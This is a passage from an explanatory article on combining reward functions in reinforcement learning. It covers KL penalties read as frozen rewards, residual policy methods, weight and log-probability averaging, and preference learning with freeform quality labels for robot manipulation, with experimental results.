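| Parking, trained by imitation | 70.9% / 83.6% | No contact in 11.3% / 66.1% |

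The new policy retained the old behavior well when the old policy was good. The imitation policy was poor at parking, and the new policy that started from it still performed much worse than the one that started from a better driver, although the penalty for touching the edges apparently helped it find the parking space.

The old policy's probabilities are reliable only in situations where it behaves sensibly. A new requirement may lead the agent into situations the old policy never encountered, where log π may favour arbitrary actions. Rewarding log π also preserves the old policy's faults, such as driving too close to pedestrians. Li and colleagues suggest also including known parts of the old task, such as avoiding collisions, in the new reward.

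### The KL penalty as a frozen reward

The same derivation gives another meaning to the KL penalty, which splits into two terms:

−β log(π_new / π_old) = β log π_old − β log π_new

The first term rewards actions that are likely under the old policy, so it acts as a fixed reward. The second encourages varied behaviour. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with this penalty optimises the old reward plus the new one, if the old policy was optimal for its reward with an entropy weight of β.

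For a language model, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −60. The frozen term is then 2 higher for the likelier response, so the new reward must be 2 higher for the other before the best policy gives them equal probability. Wang and colleagues interpret this frozen term as an implicit reward for human conversation. This assumes the original language model is a nearly optimal policy for some reward, which is a strong assumption about a model that learned to predict text. If that text contains common errors, the frozen term also favours responses that repeat them.

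The two terms don't need to have the same weight. Wang and colleagues gave them separate weights and tested the result on three simulated robots. The additional rewards were for keeping a leg joint straight (HalfCheetah), keeping the body high (Hopper) and moving sideways (Ant). The table gives the sum of old and new rewards.

| Robot | Old policy, unchanged | KL penalty | Separate weights | Trained directly on both rewards |
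|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,357 | 5,419 | 5,488 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | 5,134 | 3,864 | 4,401 | 5,143 |
| Ant | 4,875 | 4,019 | 5,568 | 6,185 |

For Hopper, both methods did worse than leaving the old policy alone. For Ant, separate weights raised the total but reduced the old reward from 4,581 to 1,341, whereas training directly on both rewards left it at 3,543. An old policy's probabilities are evidently sometimes a poor replacement for its reward. One possible reason is that these policies had the same spread of actions in every state, so their probabilities show how far an action is from the usual one, but not whether a mistake in that state would be harmless or make the robot fall.

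Part of the advantage of separate weights comes from a stronger frozen term. The frozen term's weight was 0.01 in both environments, which is 10 times the weight in the KL version for Hopper and 100 times for Ant. The KL version was therefore only weakly held near the old behaviour, and the comparison does not show how a stronger KL penalty would have performed.

Li and colleagues also had trouble with a KL penalty in the parking task, where the new policy failed to learn even the basic manoeuvre. They think staying close to the old policy's probabilities does not guarantee success at the old task. But training on r_new + ωα log π failed there too, although it is mathematically equivalent to their successful method, so at least some of the difficulty comes from how the learning algorithm handles these rewards.

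### Combining policies after training

A developer can also train a separate policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. *Rewarded Soups* (2023) introduced a simple method that fine-tunes one copy of a pre-trained neural network on each reward, then averages the copies' weights. Changing the balance between rewards requires only a new average, whereas training on a weighted sum of rewards requires another run. But a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so the average is not guaranteed to be the best policy for the averaged reward. Averaging did worse than MODPO in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments.

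Averaging log-probabilities has a firmer basis when each policy chooses a whole response at once. If π1 and π2 are the best policies for r1 and r2 with the same reference policy and the same β, then

w log π1 + (1 − w) log π2 = log πref + (w r1 + (1 − w) r2) / β + a constant for the prompt

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, so combining the policies gives the same result as training on the combined reward.

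This fails when an agent makes several decisions in turn, because each policy's values are correct only if that policy also makes the later decisions. Suppose an agent can enter the left room and take one of two prizes, one worth 10 under r1 only and the other worth 10 under r2 only, or enter the right room and receive 6 under both. Under either reward alone, the left room is worth 10 and the right room 6. Adding the values gives 20 for the left room and 12 for the right, so the agent goes left. But it can take only one prize, so the left room is worth 10 in total, less than the right room's 12. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds separately learned values in roughly this way, and it did much worse than residual Q-learning on the parking task.

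The same problem arises in language models when a method combines scores one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chittepu and colleagues note that the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation, so it is impractical to compute. Their limit on average cost is therefore precise for complete responses but only a guide when scores steer individual tokens.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoids adding the rewards together. People watch two recordings of a robot and name the qualities they want to compare, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement. For a task of moving toast to a plate, people made 1,477 comparisons on 295 pairs of recordings, using 41 labels. A single reward model takes the name of a quality as input and learns a score for that quality through the Bradley–Terry loss.

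The policy then learns to imitate recorded behaviour, with the behaviour's score for each chosen quality as an extra input. The training data might include, for example, slow and careful behaviour labelled with a low score for speed and a high score for care. Later, the user requests high scores for both. Torne and colleagues standardise each score so that requesting a high value means something similar for every quality. In the earlier example with A, B and C, a user could ask for 4 on both measures, which no weighted sum would select.

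On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. The gain over ordinary comparisons was less certain in a simulated object-sorting task, where success was 84% against 79%, a difference within the reported error. In the recordings for another simulation, the robot placed a nut quickly on the left peg and slowly on the right. The policy learned to place it quickly on the right, and the same policy could switch to the left peg when the user changed the requested scores.

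One baseline used the same reward model but averaged its scores into a single number. It succeeded in only 18% of the sorting trials. It also used a different method to train the policy, so the gap can't be attributed to averaging alone.

The separate scores are only partly modular. The reward model accepts a new quality as text, but the policy works with a fixed set, so adding a quality means retraining the policy. The user also has to request a combination of scores that the robot can achieve, and Torne and colleagues have not yet automated that choice.
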